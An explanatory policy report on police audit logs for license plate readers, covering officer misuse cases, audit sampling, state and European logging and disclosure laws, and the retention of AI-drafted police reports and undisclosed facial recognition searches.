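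Many defendants would gain little from learning about a query if the majority of courts are right, because they couldn't get the evidence excluded because of it. But if Hill is right, a defendant who never learns of the query may miss their best argument. Even then, the defendant needs only the entries connected with their case, so the Oklahoma ruling is a good reason to make prosecutors hand over those entries but a weaker reason to publish the whole log.

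### How the officers came to light

Internal audits have caught officers whose misconduct nobody outside the police had noticed. Little Rock, Arkansas, fired an officer in 2026 after an audit found 28 searches for an ex-girlfriend's plates in 10 days. In Albany, Georgia, an internal audit led to the firing and arrest of five officers, and Flock (2026) says its audit records played a key role in that case. Flock's review tool also flagged an officer in Shively, Kentucky, who had allegedly run 2,048 searches on two vehicles registered to an ex-girlfriend, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Kentucky Officer Accused of Misusing Flock Cameras 2,000 Times* (2026).

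Atlanta's police went further and reviewed 115,578 searches. They flagged about 79, or 0.07 percent, according to *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026). *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (95.5 WSB, 2026) reports that by November the department had revised its policy and begun monthly audits, and that it expected to finish investigating the flagged searches within 60 days. Outsiders couldn't have finished that investigation, because they would have had no case files to check the flagged searches against.

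Even if more than 99.9 percent of the searches in a log are proper, the rest can include an officer stalking someone. Little Rock's 28 searches would have made up about one in every 4,100 of Atlanta's. For this kind of misuse, the number of officers and targets matters more than the share of searches.

The Institute for Justice writes that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the stalking cases on its list, and that most surfaced after victims went to the police. Its entries dated July 2025 or later show a more mixed pattern, though only 15 of them clearly state what exposed the officer. It was an audit in six cases, a reporter in five, and a victim's complaint or request for a protective order in four. Because the other entries lack this detail, these counts don't show which method works best.

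Still, disclosure exposed some officers before their own departments did. In three of the five reporters' cases, the reporters had noticed unusual patterns in search logs. In one of the three, the Post's discovery led to the arrest of an officer in Georgetown, Indiana. In a separate Milwaukee case, an officer's romantic partner and the partner's ex looked up their own plates on Have I Been Flocked? and learned that the officer had allegedly searched for them nearly 180 times in two months.

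It can also be hard to tell whether the police or outsiders brought misuse to light. Joplin, Missouri, fired an officer after an internal investigation in December 2025. In Arkansas GRITA's *Police investigation finds Joplin officer improperly used surveillance tool*, Michael Williams of DeFlock Joplin, a residents' group, said he believed records requests had helped trigger the investigation. The police didn't reply to the outlet's request for comment. In Itasca, Illinois, the police fired an officer after a news organization had asked for records about plate reader misuse. A department could truthfully describe either case as an internal finding.

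However, police audits seem to have improved. In five of the six audit cases on the Institute for Justice's list, the department acted in May 2026 or later, soon after Flock introduced its automatic review tool. The five Albany arrests were in July, before the Post published its investigation, so departments weren't only reacting to that story.

David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, told the Post that the known cases were "an infinitesimally small number" beside the hundreds of thousands of officers nationwide. Even among Flock's own 140,000 active users, the 46 Flock cases in the Post's count are about one in 3,000. But that rate includes only the people who were caught. By late September, the Post's count had doubled to at least 100 police employees, as quoted in Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis*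 (2026). Misuse is unlikely to have doubled in seven weeks, but more people were looking for it. Nobody yet knows how many cases there would be if every department looked.

### How many searches would a reviewer have to read?

An internal audit can be very small. In *Biannual Flock Audit* (Goin, 2026), a police sergeant in Lincoln, California, reports on 15 randomly selected inquiries and finds all 15 legitimate, although officers had twice left out a case or incident number. A sample of 15 can't rule out much. If 18 percent of a department's searches were improper, a random sample of 15 would include no improper searches about one time in 20.

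A rare pattern is even harder to find this way. Suppose an officer makes 28 improper searches, as in Little Rock, and a reviewer reads a random 1 percent of the log. The reviewer has about a 25 percent chance (1 − 0.99^28) of seeing at least one of them. Reading 5 percent of the log raises that chance to about 76 percent.

The table compares Little Rock with two larger cases, one in Mauldin, South Carolina, and the one in Shively.

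| Improper searches | Chance that a 1% review includes at least one | Chance that a 5% review includes at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 (Little Rock) | 25% | 76% |
| 166 (Mauldin) | 81% | Over 99% |
| 2,048 (Shively, alleged) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

These figures give the chance that a reviewer sees an improper search, not the chance that the reviewer recognizes it. An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, admitted looking up a woman's vehicle and labeling the searches as "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint. FITSNews' *Two Greer Police Officers Terminated for Abusing Flock Cameras, SLED Reviewing Allegations* (2026) reports that Greer, South Carolina, fired two officers accused in state records of entering "deceitful" or "false" information. A reviewer who sampled one of those entries and read only the stated reason would probably have approved it.

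The Shively case suggests that sample size often isn't the main problem. The officer allegedly averaged more than 13 searches a day for five months, so a review of 1 percent of the log would have included about 20 of them. Either nobody reviewed that much, or the reviewer accepted the reasons given for the searches.

Counting every search works better than sampling. A reviewer can sort the whole log by officer and plate, then look at the pairs that appear most often. Little Rock's 28 searches in 10 days would stand out whatever reason the officer had typed. The count takes minutes on an ordinary computer, and the reviewer then needs to open only a few case files.

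Counting how often an officer searches for the same plate would still produce false alarms, since a detective may have good reason to follow one car for weeks. It could also miss an officer who spreads searches across several vehicles or uses a colleague's login. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's account to track an ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Counting would have flagged the plate but identified the wrong officer.

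This favors internal review, because a supervisor has every column and, unlike an outsider, can follow up to explain a suspicious pattern. Outsiders can make the same count only from an organization audit that still identifies the officer and the plate, at least by a code. With that audit, they can find suspicious patterns in a department where no supervisor has looked.

Supervisors also have little power over other agencies. Woodburn's police could see in their network audit that thousands of agencies had searched their cameras, but they couldn't open a case file in Texas or discipline an officer there. Only the agency that made a search has the authority to check it, so police in Washington couldn't check the Texas sergeant's search of cameras there for the woman who had had an abortion.

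### Mistaken outsiders and cautious officers

One of the reasonable objections police have to outside review is that outsiders misread entries. An officer who has searched for one plate fifty times may be stalking someone or investigating a kidnapping, and a false accusation could ruin a career. Replacing the officer's name with a code would reduce that risk and still let anyone count repeated searches. Reporters can also ask the department for an explanation before they publish, as the Post did with several agencies.

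Officers might also avoid lawful searches if they expect strangers to read about them. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises agencies and vendors, told the Post that rules that significantly limit plate readers could "chill the use of them altogether". He was speaking about restrictions in general, and nobody seems to have measured whether releasing a log has this effect. The effect is plausible for an officer acting on a hunch, but less so for one who has a stolen car to find and a case number. In cases like Kyle's, courts are now deciding, in part, whether the law should protect searches based on a hunch. Quinn also warns that requiring a warrant could delay officers in an emergency, but releasing a log weeks later wouldn't cause that delay.

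The objection about bland reasons has better evidence, such as the Irvine police's suggestion that officers use a different term. Publicity may well teach officers to write only "investigation", but many already did so when they had little reason to expect anyone else to read it. DeFlock Joplin found that 85 percent of the searches in its city's log had a one-word reason, and that officers had linked less than 3 percent to a criminal case. Bland reasons also hide misuse from an internal reviewer who relies on the reason field, though they do much less to hide it from one who counts repeated searches or asks for the case number.

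Flock makes a similar argument for refusing to disclose the criteria its tool uses to identify abnormal searches, saying officers could use them to avoid detection. That is fair up to a point, but unless outsiders can test the tool, nobody can say how many offenders it misses. Max Isaacs, of the Policing Project, told the Post that the tool shouldn't replace human audits until there is evidence that it works.

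### Flock's new rules

Nine days after the Post published its investigation, Flock announced its current rules, which require case numbers and automatic review. Langley said the company hadn't done this earlier because it had hoped local lawmakers would force agencies to turn the features on. "And they haven't," he said. A year before, he had told Forbes that he didn't think it was Flock's job "to police the police".

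The changes address much of the complaint about neglect, because the tool runs even in a department where nobody has time to read the log. It looks for repeated searches of one plate and for bursts of searches in the middle of the night. The Braselton chief's searches would have fit both patterns.

An alert about a police chief could still go to the chief, who in some towns is the agency's Flock administrator. An automatic lockout, which Flock was still considering when it announced the rules, would have the same weakness, because an administrator in the agency would have to review the officer's searches. Langley hopes that mayors and city managers will press for regular audits or bring in outside police to supervise. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union supports compulsory case numbers but says they would help a department "well-managed enough to care".

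The rules also cover only Flock's customers, and four of the Post's 50 cases involved other companies' plate readers. A company can weaken its rules if customers object, so Isaacs argues that the law should require such safeguards.

### Outside review without publication

Someone outside the police could check the logs without publishing them. The best example comes from intelligence work. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The FBI can search these communications for information about Americans. Justice Department lawyers audit those searches and report violations to a special court that meets in secret. A court opinion that the government released in May 2023 described about 278,000 improper searches over several years, including a batch on 19,000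 donors to a congressional campaign.

By then, the FBI had already changed its system. Its software had included Section 702 data in searches by default, but agents now had to choose to include it and get a lawyer's approval for large batches of queries. Queries about Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to 119,383 the following year, 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, according to annual statistics from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The first drop exaggerates the effect of the reforms, because about 1.9 million of the 2021 queries concerned attempted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but the later drops are still large.

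This is strong evidence that outside reviewers can find misuse on a large scale without publishing the log. They had access to the FBI's reasons and a court to report to. But the public learned the totals and the main violations, and that put pressure on Congress, which had to renew the law or let it expire. In April 2024, Congress renewed it for only two years and added further limits on queries. There is no way to know whether the FBI would have made the same changes if everything had stayed secret.

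Outside reviews of local police are much more modest. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* checked the police department's quarterly audits and found their figures generally accurate, though some data was missing or late. It also recommended changes to the city's contract with Flock to prevent unauthorized sharing. The Minnesota Security Consortium's *Wyoming Police Department 2026 Flock ALPR Audit Executive Summary* (2026) reports an outside auditor's check of a Minnesota police department's compliance with a state statute. The auditor sampled the audit trail to test the system's logging. That test is worth doing, but a log that works perfectly can still contain improper searches, such as the 28 for an officer's ex-girlfriend.

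## What does the law already require police to log and disclose?

About half of US states have no statute specifically about license plate readers. Police in those states have logs mainly because Flock and its competitors build logging into their software, and who can read the logs depends on each state's general public records law. The number of states with plate reader rules is growing. The *Model Automatic License Plate Recognition System Act* (2026), a draft law that the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association wrote for states to copy, reports that 23 states had them in September 2025. State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 28 by November 2026. The two groups may count differently, so the real increase could be smaller.

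Plate reader laws don't always cover logs. All the laws LAPPA found limit how long police can keep plate data, from three minutes in New Hampshire to five years in Alabama, but only 11 states required agencies to report on how they use the cameras. California, Virginia, Washington and Oregon have detailed rules on logs. These states require officers to record mostly the same information, but their rules on who may read it differ sharply.

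### What officers must record

California's rule, which the state passed in 2015 as SB 34, is the oldest and shortest of the four. Civil Code section 1798.90.52 requires an agency to record the date and time of each search, the plate or other search terms, the username and the purpose. Marsh, the invented officer who searched for plate ABC1234, could meet the purpose requirement by typing "investigation".

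A 2025 law in the Code of Virginia, *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, also requires logs to include the type of offense and the number of the case or emergency call. It defines the audit trail as the records of "queries and responses", which suggests that a log should show what the system returned as well as what the officer searched for. Recording results would fill one of the largest gaps in Flock's audits. But the list of fields that follows the definition doesn't include results, so a vendor could argue that its existing log is enough.

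The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), which the governor signed on March 30, requires agencies to log the same basic facts, plus the location of the cameras and every time someone exports, downloads or shares plate data. Agencies must also obtain and keep the vendor's copy of the log, which protects the record if the contract ends.

Oregon's governor signed *Senate Bill 1516* (2026) a day later. Officers must enter the specific crime and any case number, in addition to the user, time, search terms and purpose. When they search on behalf of a federal or out-of-state agency, they must record how many cameras they used and name the agency. Researchers in Washington state found the Yakima County searches only because a user had volunteered that name, typing "ICE" as the reason. Under Oregon's law, an officer doing another agency an improper favor could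 still leave its name out.

Oregon also requires anyone who adds a car to a hotlist to record the purpose, their own name and the name of any colleague who asked for the entry. Flock's organization audit omits hotlists.

All four laws require a separate entry, with the plate and the username, for each of Marsh's forty searches. A supervisor who checked the entries could find the pattern in any of these states.

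### The California bill that required a case number

California lawmakers tried to strengthen their rule in 2025 with SB 274. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 274*, would have blocked any search without a valid, current case number from the agency making the search. Certain state task forces could have entered their name and their commander's name instead.

This would have stopped users from getting into the system by typing "investigation". But the bill would have replaced the purpose field with a case number instead of requiring both. SB 274 would therefore have helped internal reviewers a lot but outsiders only a little, because a supervisor can look up a case number, while a reporter who sees only "25-01187" learns less than one who sees "stolen vehicle".

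The bill also limited most plate data to 60 days, restricted sharing between agencies and told the state's Department of Justice to audit agencies at random each year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 1, 2025. The California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025) prints Newsom's reasons:

- Police may not realize that they need old plate data for a cold case until after 60 days.
- Limits on sharing could slow the response to crimes such as highway shootings, where a suspect quickly crosses into another jurisdiction.
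- Police could use the data only to find people or vehicles suspected of involvement in crime, and so couldn't look for missing persons.
- The state budget had no money for the audits.

The bill's text gives some support to the objection about missing persons. One clause restricted police to suspects, but another allowed hotlists of missing people, so the drafting was at least confused. The objection about cost is weaker, because the bill required the audits only if lawmakers funded them. Newsom didn't object to the case number rule, so a bill containing only that rule might have survived, though this is a guess.

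The veto stood, and another bill failed in 2026. California has failed five times since 2022 to regulate the technology, according to Abridged's *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). Flock's planned case number requirement will give its California customers part of what SB 274 proposed, though the bill, unlike Flock's requirement, had no emergency bypass.

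### How long the log lasts

The Code of Virginia requires police to destroy audit data after two years unless an investigation or court case needs it. The Washington State Legislature requires agencies to keep the data for two years but doesn't require them to destroy it afterwards. Someone in Virginia who learns of an officer's stalking three years later will probably find that the audit data is gone.

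Oregon exempts audits from its 30-day limit on keeping license plate data but sets no retention period for them. California's logging section sets no retention period either.

In Virginia and Washington, police must normally delete the plate data itself after 21 days. Virginia requires an internal audit at least every 30 days, so by the time reviewers check a search from the first week of the month, the system may have deleted all the data that search returned. Washington requires only one internal audit a year, and by then reviewers could repeat hardly any of the searches.

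### Who may read the entries

The Code of Virginia closes audit logs to the public by exempting both license plate data and audit trail data from the state's freedom of information law. Police may share the logs with other police agencies, prosecutors, the vendor and defendants who are entitled to them, or under a court order or subpoena. It is therefore still possible to sue for the logs, and the Institute for Justice obtained two years of Norfolk's searches that way, but few residents can sue a city to find out whether an officer has looked them up.

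Two Virginia legislators, Delegate Irene Shin and Senator Danica Roem, want to change this and hope the legislature will act in the session that begins in January. "We can't even check to see who accessed this data," Shin said in *Some Virginia lawmakers want more transparency for data* (Pope, 2026). Utah lawmakers have drafted a bill that would place new transparency duties on police who use plate readers, according to KSL's *Utah lawmakers unveil draft legislation aimed at regulating police use*.

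Washington's public records exemption covers the data the cameras collect but not audit trails (Association of Washington Cities, 2026). Agencies must partly redact any search term that contains a unique identifier, such as a plate number. If an agency released the Marsh entry with the plate as "ABC\*\*\*\*", a reader could still notice forty searches for what looked like the same car.

But the statute doesn't define "partly". Sarah Doar's *Closing the Blinds* (2026), written for MRSC, a nonprofit that advises Washington's local governments, notes the rule on partial redaction but advises agencies to redact plate data wherever it appears in a log. An agency that removed the whole plate would make the forty searches much harder to find. It would have some reason to be cautious, since willfully sharing plate or audit data in violation of the law is a gross misdemeanor. Doar warns that this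 penalty may override the usual protection for officials who release records in good faith.

Doar also thinks the exemption applies to requests filed before the law took effect, but she doesn't think agencies can use it to withhold a whole email or report just because it contains plate data.

The Washington State Legislature also made an exception for "bona fide research", but the exception covers license plate data without identifying information and has little to do with logs. The definition comes from an older state law on research records. It covers scientists and graduate students, but would probably exclude reporters and campaign groups.

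The Oregon Legislative Assembly requires police agencies to publish audit log entries without waiting for a request. Each month, the vendor must give the police a searchable audit that lists every search with a user identifier, the time and the purpose. Every three months, it must provide a second audit of searches run for outside agencies, naming both the agency that ran each search and the one that requested it. Police have two days to post each audit on their website or have the vendor make it public directly.

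The published audits contain much less than the log. Officers have to record the search terms and any case number, but the vendor doesn't have to include either in the audit. Marsh's forty searches would therefore appear in public as forty entries by one user, mixed in with that user's other searches, with nothing to show that they concerned the same car. A reader might notice a run of searches at 3 a.m., but not if the agency had removed the user identifiers. An agency might remove them because the law requires it to take out "all personally identifiable information". The law lists plates and vehicle features as examples but doesn't make clear whether an officer's code counts.

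Oregon's rule may also take years to apply fully in some towns. Police with an older vendor contract can keep using their system under that contract's terms until they renew it, as long as they follow the new rules on use and logging. That probably lets them delay publishing the audits too, although the text isn't explicit.

California's logging section has no rule on public access, so requesters have to rely on the state's general public records act. Secure Justice used that act to obtain logs from nine agencies, and El Cajon released 16 million rows under it with every reason blacked out. The records requesters receive depend on which exemptions an agency claims and whether a court accepts them.

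Here is what a resident could expect to learn about one of Marsh's searches in each state:

- In Virginia, nothing without a court case.
- In Washington, the officer, time, purpose and case number, and at best part of the plate.
- In Oregon, a user code, time and purpose, on a website.
- In California, anything from a nearly complete entry to a row of black boxes.

### Annual reports

Virginia requires more disclosure about totals than about individual searches. By April 1 each year, police must report how many searches they ran, for which purposes and offenses, and which other agencies have access. They must also report the race, ethnicity, age and gender of drivers they stopped because of an alert and of suspects they charged after a search. The Code of Virginia requires agencies to post these reports online, but lets them leave out material that might compromise "sensitive criminal justice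 information".

Neither Washington nor Oregon requires those demographic figures. The figures could show whether police stop Black drivers unusually often because of plate readers, which no audit log can show. Each report also includes the number of unauthorized uses the department has "identified", but a department that never looks for misuse can truthfully report zero. Because the log is secret, outsiders can't easily check the number.

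Washington State requires agencies to publish more about results. Their annual reports, first due December 1, 2027, must give the number of alerts that led to stops or arrests, the number of prosecutions that followed and the number of stolen vehicles recovered. The reports must also cover searches that returned results, camera locations, the outcome of the internal audit and the name of every government body that obtained plate data or logs. Woodburn's police had to read the reports for 354 investigations to work out how often Flock had helped. Washington's agencies will need to collect similar information routinely, which could be expensive for small departments.

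Oregon's monthly audits include the number of searches, alerts, users, cameras and unique vehicles photographed, the locations of fixed cameras, and the agencies with access. They don't cover arrests or mistaken stops, so the public will be able to see how many searches police ran but not whether any of them helped.

Ky Fireside, a member of the working group on license plate readers that preceded the bill, considers the published audits essential. In *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (Nanguneri, 2026), Fireside credits the public with finding every misuse of the system that "we found", through records requests and transparency portals. The national cases are more mixed, since police audits have also caught a fair number of officers.

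### What happens when someone breaks the rules

Virginia and Washington both make it a crime to search plate data for an unauthorized purpose. In Virginia, the offense is a Class 1 misdemeanor, punishable by up to 12 months in jail. These laws matter because ordinary criminal law may not cover a nosy search, as the Jerome County sheriff's case in Idaho showed.

The Virginia offense also covers willfully sharing audit data for a purpose the statute doesn't permit, and informing the public about police conduct isn't a permitted purpose. A whistleblower who gave a reporter logs showing that an officer had used the tool to stalk someone might therefore face the same charge as the officer.

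Virginia's most powerful sanction is probably its rule on evidence. Prosecutors can't use evidence that police obtained by violating certain parts of the Code of Virginia, including the requirement that officers fill in every audit field before they search. If courts apply this rule literally, the state could lose a conviction because an officer skipped the case number. Defense lawyers have a strong motive to look for such gaps, and they can get log entries through the normal exchange of evidence before trial.

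Washington excludes evidence only when someone knowingly broke the rules on permitted uses. The rules on logging are in a different section, so a blank field in a log wouldn't be enough on its own. But people harmed by any violation can sue, and if they win, a court can make the other side pay their legal costs.

California allows such lawsuits too, with damages of at least $2,500. But a person has to learn about the search before they can sue, and the state doesn't require police to tell anyone.

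Oregon's plate reader law mostly targets vendors. A driver can sue a company that misuses the driver's plate data deliberately or through gross negligence, and anyone can ask a court to stop the misuse. Fireside told Nanguneri that this leaves enforcement to individuals, who would need "very powerful lawyers" willing to wait for payment. The plate reader sections set no fine for a police department that publishes its audit late or not at all. A resident might be able to enforce publication through the public records law, because the Oregon Legislative Assembly amended it to require disclosure of the audits.

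### Two model bills from February 2026

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and LAPPA both published draft laws in February 2026. The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) makes audit and access logs public records after the agency has redacted plates and other vehicle details, while LAPPA's draft makes the logs confidential.

Each draft has a gap. The ACLU's bill would make the logs public but wouldn't require agencies to keep any. This may not matter with Flock, whose system creates them automatically, but an agency with a cheaper system could keep no logs and still comply. Fully redacting plates would also hide repeated searches for one person, unless the agency replaced each plate with a code.

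LAPPA's draft requires a log of the user, time, search terms, purpose and, where one applies, case number. The draft also closes these logs, but its commentary on that rule mentions only plate data and gives no reason for closing the logs. LAPPA took much of the text from Virginia's law and may have copied this rule with it. The White House drug policy office funded the draft, and the four advisers LAPPA names work for police or security programs.

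In exchange for secrecy, LAPPA would require an auditor to check each agency's system every two years and the agency to publish the results. If the audits revealed a pattern of serious violations, the state attorney general would have to suspend the system. None of the four state laws has such a strong sanction for an agency. But LAPPA puts the word "independent" in brackets, leaving each state to decide whether to keep it, and its commentary allows an agency to audit itself, so an attorney general could be relying on a police department to report its own violations.

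The ACLU's bill would let car owners request "data and information" about their own vehicle, which would have helped Marci Bakely, the Georgia woman whose former boyfriend tracked her with Flock. The wording seems broad enough to include log entries, although a court might limit it to camera records. To stop an abusive partner from using this right, everyone who regularly drives the car would have to sign the request, and a person under a protection order involving another owner or driver couldn't make one. The bill also sets damages of $1,000 for people who can't prove a specific loss.

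### Laws about tools rather than searches

Some transparency laws cover surveillance tools but not their logs. New York City's 2020 Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. The policy must describe what the tool can do, who may use it, how long the police keep the data and which outside bodies can get it. A New Yorker can find out that the police have plate readers and what rules apply, but the act doesn't require the department to release a record of any search.

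Under the United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies similarly publish a description of an algorithmic tool and its purpose, data and risks. The standard is compulsory for central government departments and some of their agencies, but voluntary for local police forces.

Such descriptions are useful before a city buys a tool, and they help people work out which records to request. But they wouldn't have exposed any of the officers in the Post's investigation, whose departments generally had policies against stalking.

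### Europe gives the logs to regulators

Under Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 EU data protection law for police and prosecutors, police in every member state must keep logs, whether the tool is a plate reader, a facial recognition system or an ordinary database. They must log when they collect, change, consult, disclose, combine or erase personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, as far as possible, the person responsible. Some older systems had until May 2026 to comply.

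Police have to show these logs to the national data protection authority when it asks. Police may use the logs only to check that their own work is lawful, to protect the data, or in criminal proceedings. Informing the public is not a permitted use. The directive sets no minimum period for keeping a log.

People in the EU can ask what data the police hold about them and who has received it, subject to limits that protect investigations. This might not be enough for someone in Bakely's position, because an officer who searches the department's own system probably doesn't count as a recipient.

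The EU's 2024 AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems, which include most police facial recognition but not ordinary plate reading. For each use, a facial recognition system must log the start and end time, the database it searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. These records would help an investigator reconstruct a false match. The Act doesn't require the system to log the officer's reason or, when a search finds nothing, the picture of the person. The requirement to log a reason would have to come from the directive.

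Police must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is a quarter of Washington's two-year retention period and less than half of the 13 months over which the Braselton chief searched for Bakely.

When police use facial recognition on recorded footage, they must document each use in the case file and send regulators an annual report, which can leave out sensitive operational details. Live facial recognition in public places has stricter rules, and police must notify regulators of each use. The European Commission publishes yearly totals for live use, but not records of individual uses.

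The act also creates a public database of high-risk systems, but police tools go into a separate section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. New York's POST Act is more open in this respect because it requires police to disclose which tools they have. Neither the AI Act nor the directive gives researchers a right to study police logs, although the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers study data from large online platforms.

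Most of these duties don't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, moved the date to December 2, 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then don't have to comply until August 2, 2030, unless their design changes significantly. The rules on live facial recognition have applied since February 2025.

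### Britain drops the reason

Section 62 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 closely follows the EU directive. Police must log when someone consults or discloses personal data and, as far as possible, who did it. They also had to record a justification until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed that duty. Police must show the logs to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, on request.

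The government argued that officers who misuse a system are unlikely to give an honest reason, and that typing a reason each time wastes police time. The American cases offer some support for the first point. In one, a Menasha officer logged "welfare" checks.

Still, the reason field has exposed other kinds of misuse. The Texas abortion search, the searches for ICE and the residency checks in Buford all came to light because officers wrote down what they were doing, apparently without thinking it was wrong. Even a false reason can expose misuse, because a supervisor can check it against the case file. British police forces can still ask officers for a reason, but this part of the law no longer requires them to.

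American lawmakers and Flock are trying to make the stated reason more precise, but Britain has decided that this isn't worth the effort. Britain's choice is easier to defend where a regulator can demand both the log and the case file. It would do more damage in the United States, where outsiders often have only the log.

### The laws side by side

| Law or model bill | Duty to log each use | Minimum or maximum period for logs | Who can read entries | What the public gets without asking | Main sanctions |
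| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 34 | Yes | None in the logging section | Public, subject to general exemptions | Usage policy | Lawsuits, at least $2,500 |
| Virginia | Yes, with offense type and case number | Two-year maximum, with exceptions | Police, prosecutors, vendor, courts, defendants | Annual report | Misdemeanor, loss of evidence |
| Washington | Yes, with camera locations and exports | Two-year minimum | Public on request, with identifiers partly redacted | Annual report from 2027 | Misdemeanor, lawsuits, some loss of evidence |
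| Oregon | Yes, with crime type and outside agency | None | Public, without plates | Monthly and quarterly audits | Lawsuits against vendors |
| ACLU model | No | None | Public, without vehicle details | Annual report | Lawsuits, $1,000 or actual damages |
| LAPPA model | Yes | Two-year maximum, with exceptions | Police, prosecutors, courts, auditors, defendants | Annual report, audit results | Misdemeanor, lawsuits, suspension |
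| New York City, POST Act | No | None | No rule on logs | Policy for each tool | None specific to logs |
| EU, Law Enforcement Directive | Yes | None | Regulator | Nothing from the logs | Set by each country |
| EU, AI Act (high-risk rules from December 2027) | Yes, for high-risk systems | Six-month minimum | Regulators | Yearly totals for live facial recognition | Fines, with national rules for public bodies |
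| UK, section 62 | Yes, without a reason since the 2025 Act | None | Regulator | Nothing from the logs | Regulator's orders and fines |

Seven of the eight enacted laws in the table require a log, but only Oregon's makes police publish individual entries. Washington's requires some redaction but lets anyone who asks see the log. Lawmakers also seem to regulate the cameras more readily than they require disclosure. In LAPPA's national count, fewer than half of the 23 states with plate reader rules required any reporting.

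One likely reason is that the software creates the log with little effort from the police, but someone has to redact a public copy and answer questions about it. Oregon avoids some of that work by making the vendor produce the audits and by leaving plate numbers out of them. Without the plate numbers, though, residents can't see when an officer keeps searching for the same car.

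## Why are logs missing, incomplete or unreliable?

A right to read audit logs is of little use if the logs don't exist or don't record what the police did. With AI report-writing tools and facial recognition, the problem often starts before any log entry is written.

### AI drafts that nobody kept

Axon's Draft One uses a variant of ChatGPT to draft police reports. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement about having reviewed it and pastes the text into the department's records system. In July 2025, EFF reported that Axon kept no copy of the original draft, which disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had explained the design at a roundtable, saying that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers.

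Without the software's draft, nobody can check whether an error in a report came from the software or the officer. Draft One works from the audio and doesn't process the video. If a report says that a man made a threatening gesture, the software may have guessed this from the conversation, or the officer may have added it. An officer accused of lying could therefore blame the software.

Axon told Ars Technica (*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*) that Draft One mirrors the way police have always written reports, in which only the approved version is kept. An Axon employee also compared it to a word processor. EFF replies that a Draft One report has two authors, unlike a report typed in a word processor. EFF has the better argument, at least about the first draft, because the software generates a separate account from only a recording, whereas a sentence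 an officer deletes came from someone who was at the scene.

The audit log in Axon's Draft One showed when an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but some departments couldn't use it even to count their AI-written reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure at the bottom of each report and could search for the words "Draft One". EFF reports that police in Frederick, Colorado, could find theirs until they turned off the automatic disclosure. Axon had been keeping its own list of the Frederick reports.

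Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 524 has required police to keep the first AI draft of a report and a usage record for as long as they keep the official report, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to keep every AI-generated draft and interim version. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police lobbying group, objected that this would burden short-staffed departments, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025), and lawmakers narrowed the bill.

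When the law passed, EFF pointed out that Draft One couldn't comply with it. Axon has since changed the product, and the May 2026 edition of its guide describes a setting, planned for December 2025, that saves the original draft. The setting is off by default, so a department in a state without such a law can leave it off. It is available only in the United States and doesn't save the officer's later edits.

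Departments can also set the system to delete a draft when it deletes the footage behind it. A California department that keeps reports longer than footage would break the law by doing this, and the guide tells such departments not to use this setting.

The narrower law has a drawback, because an officer who dislikes a draft can ask for a longer one, or discard it and start again. If the department has only the first version, a sentence that the software added in the second would look like the officer's own work. The guide doesn't make clear which version Axon saves when there is more than one.

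Officers can type or dictate details before Axon's software writes a draft, and some departments let them generate one without any footage. Axon logs that the officer added details, but not what they were. If the saved draft says that a driver smelled of alcohol but nobody mentions it in the footage, a defense lawyer can't tell whether the officer added the detail or the software invented it.

Other parts of the log have improved. Departments can now run a report on Draft One use by all their officers, which addresses one of EFF's complaints. The log also records the type of incident and the level of the charge. Draft One blocks reports about felonies by default, and these entries let a supervisor see when an officer was blocked, relabeled the incident as something minor and tried again.

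### Face searches run by another department

Even a complete log of a facial recognition search is of little use to a defendant who doesn't know the search happened. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after using the software to connect them to crimes, often without telling them about the search. The Post had records of more than 1,000 investigations from police departments in 15 states, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*.

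Officers often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means" or credited a human witness, according to the extract in Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds*. The extract also says that police in Coral Springs, Florida, instructed officers not to reveal that they had used facial recognition. These omissions can do serious harm when the match is wrong. Police in St. Louis wrongly arrested Chris Gatlin after a facial recognition match, and he spent 16 months in detention. Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI* counts at least eight such wrongful arrests nationwide.

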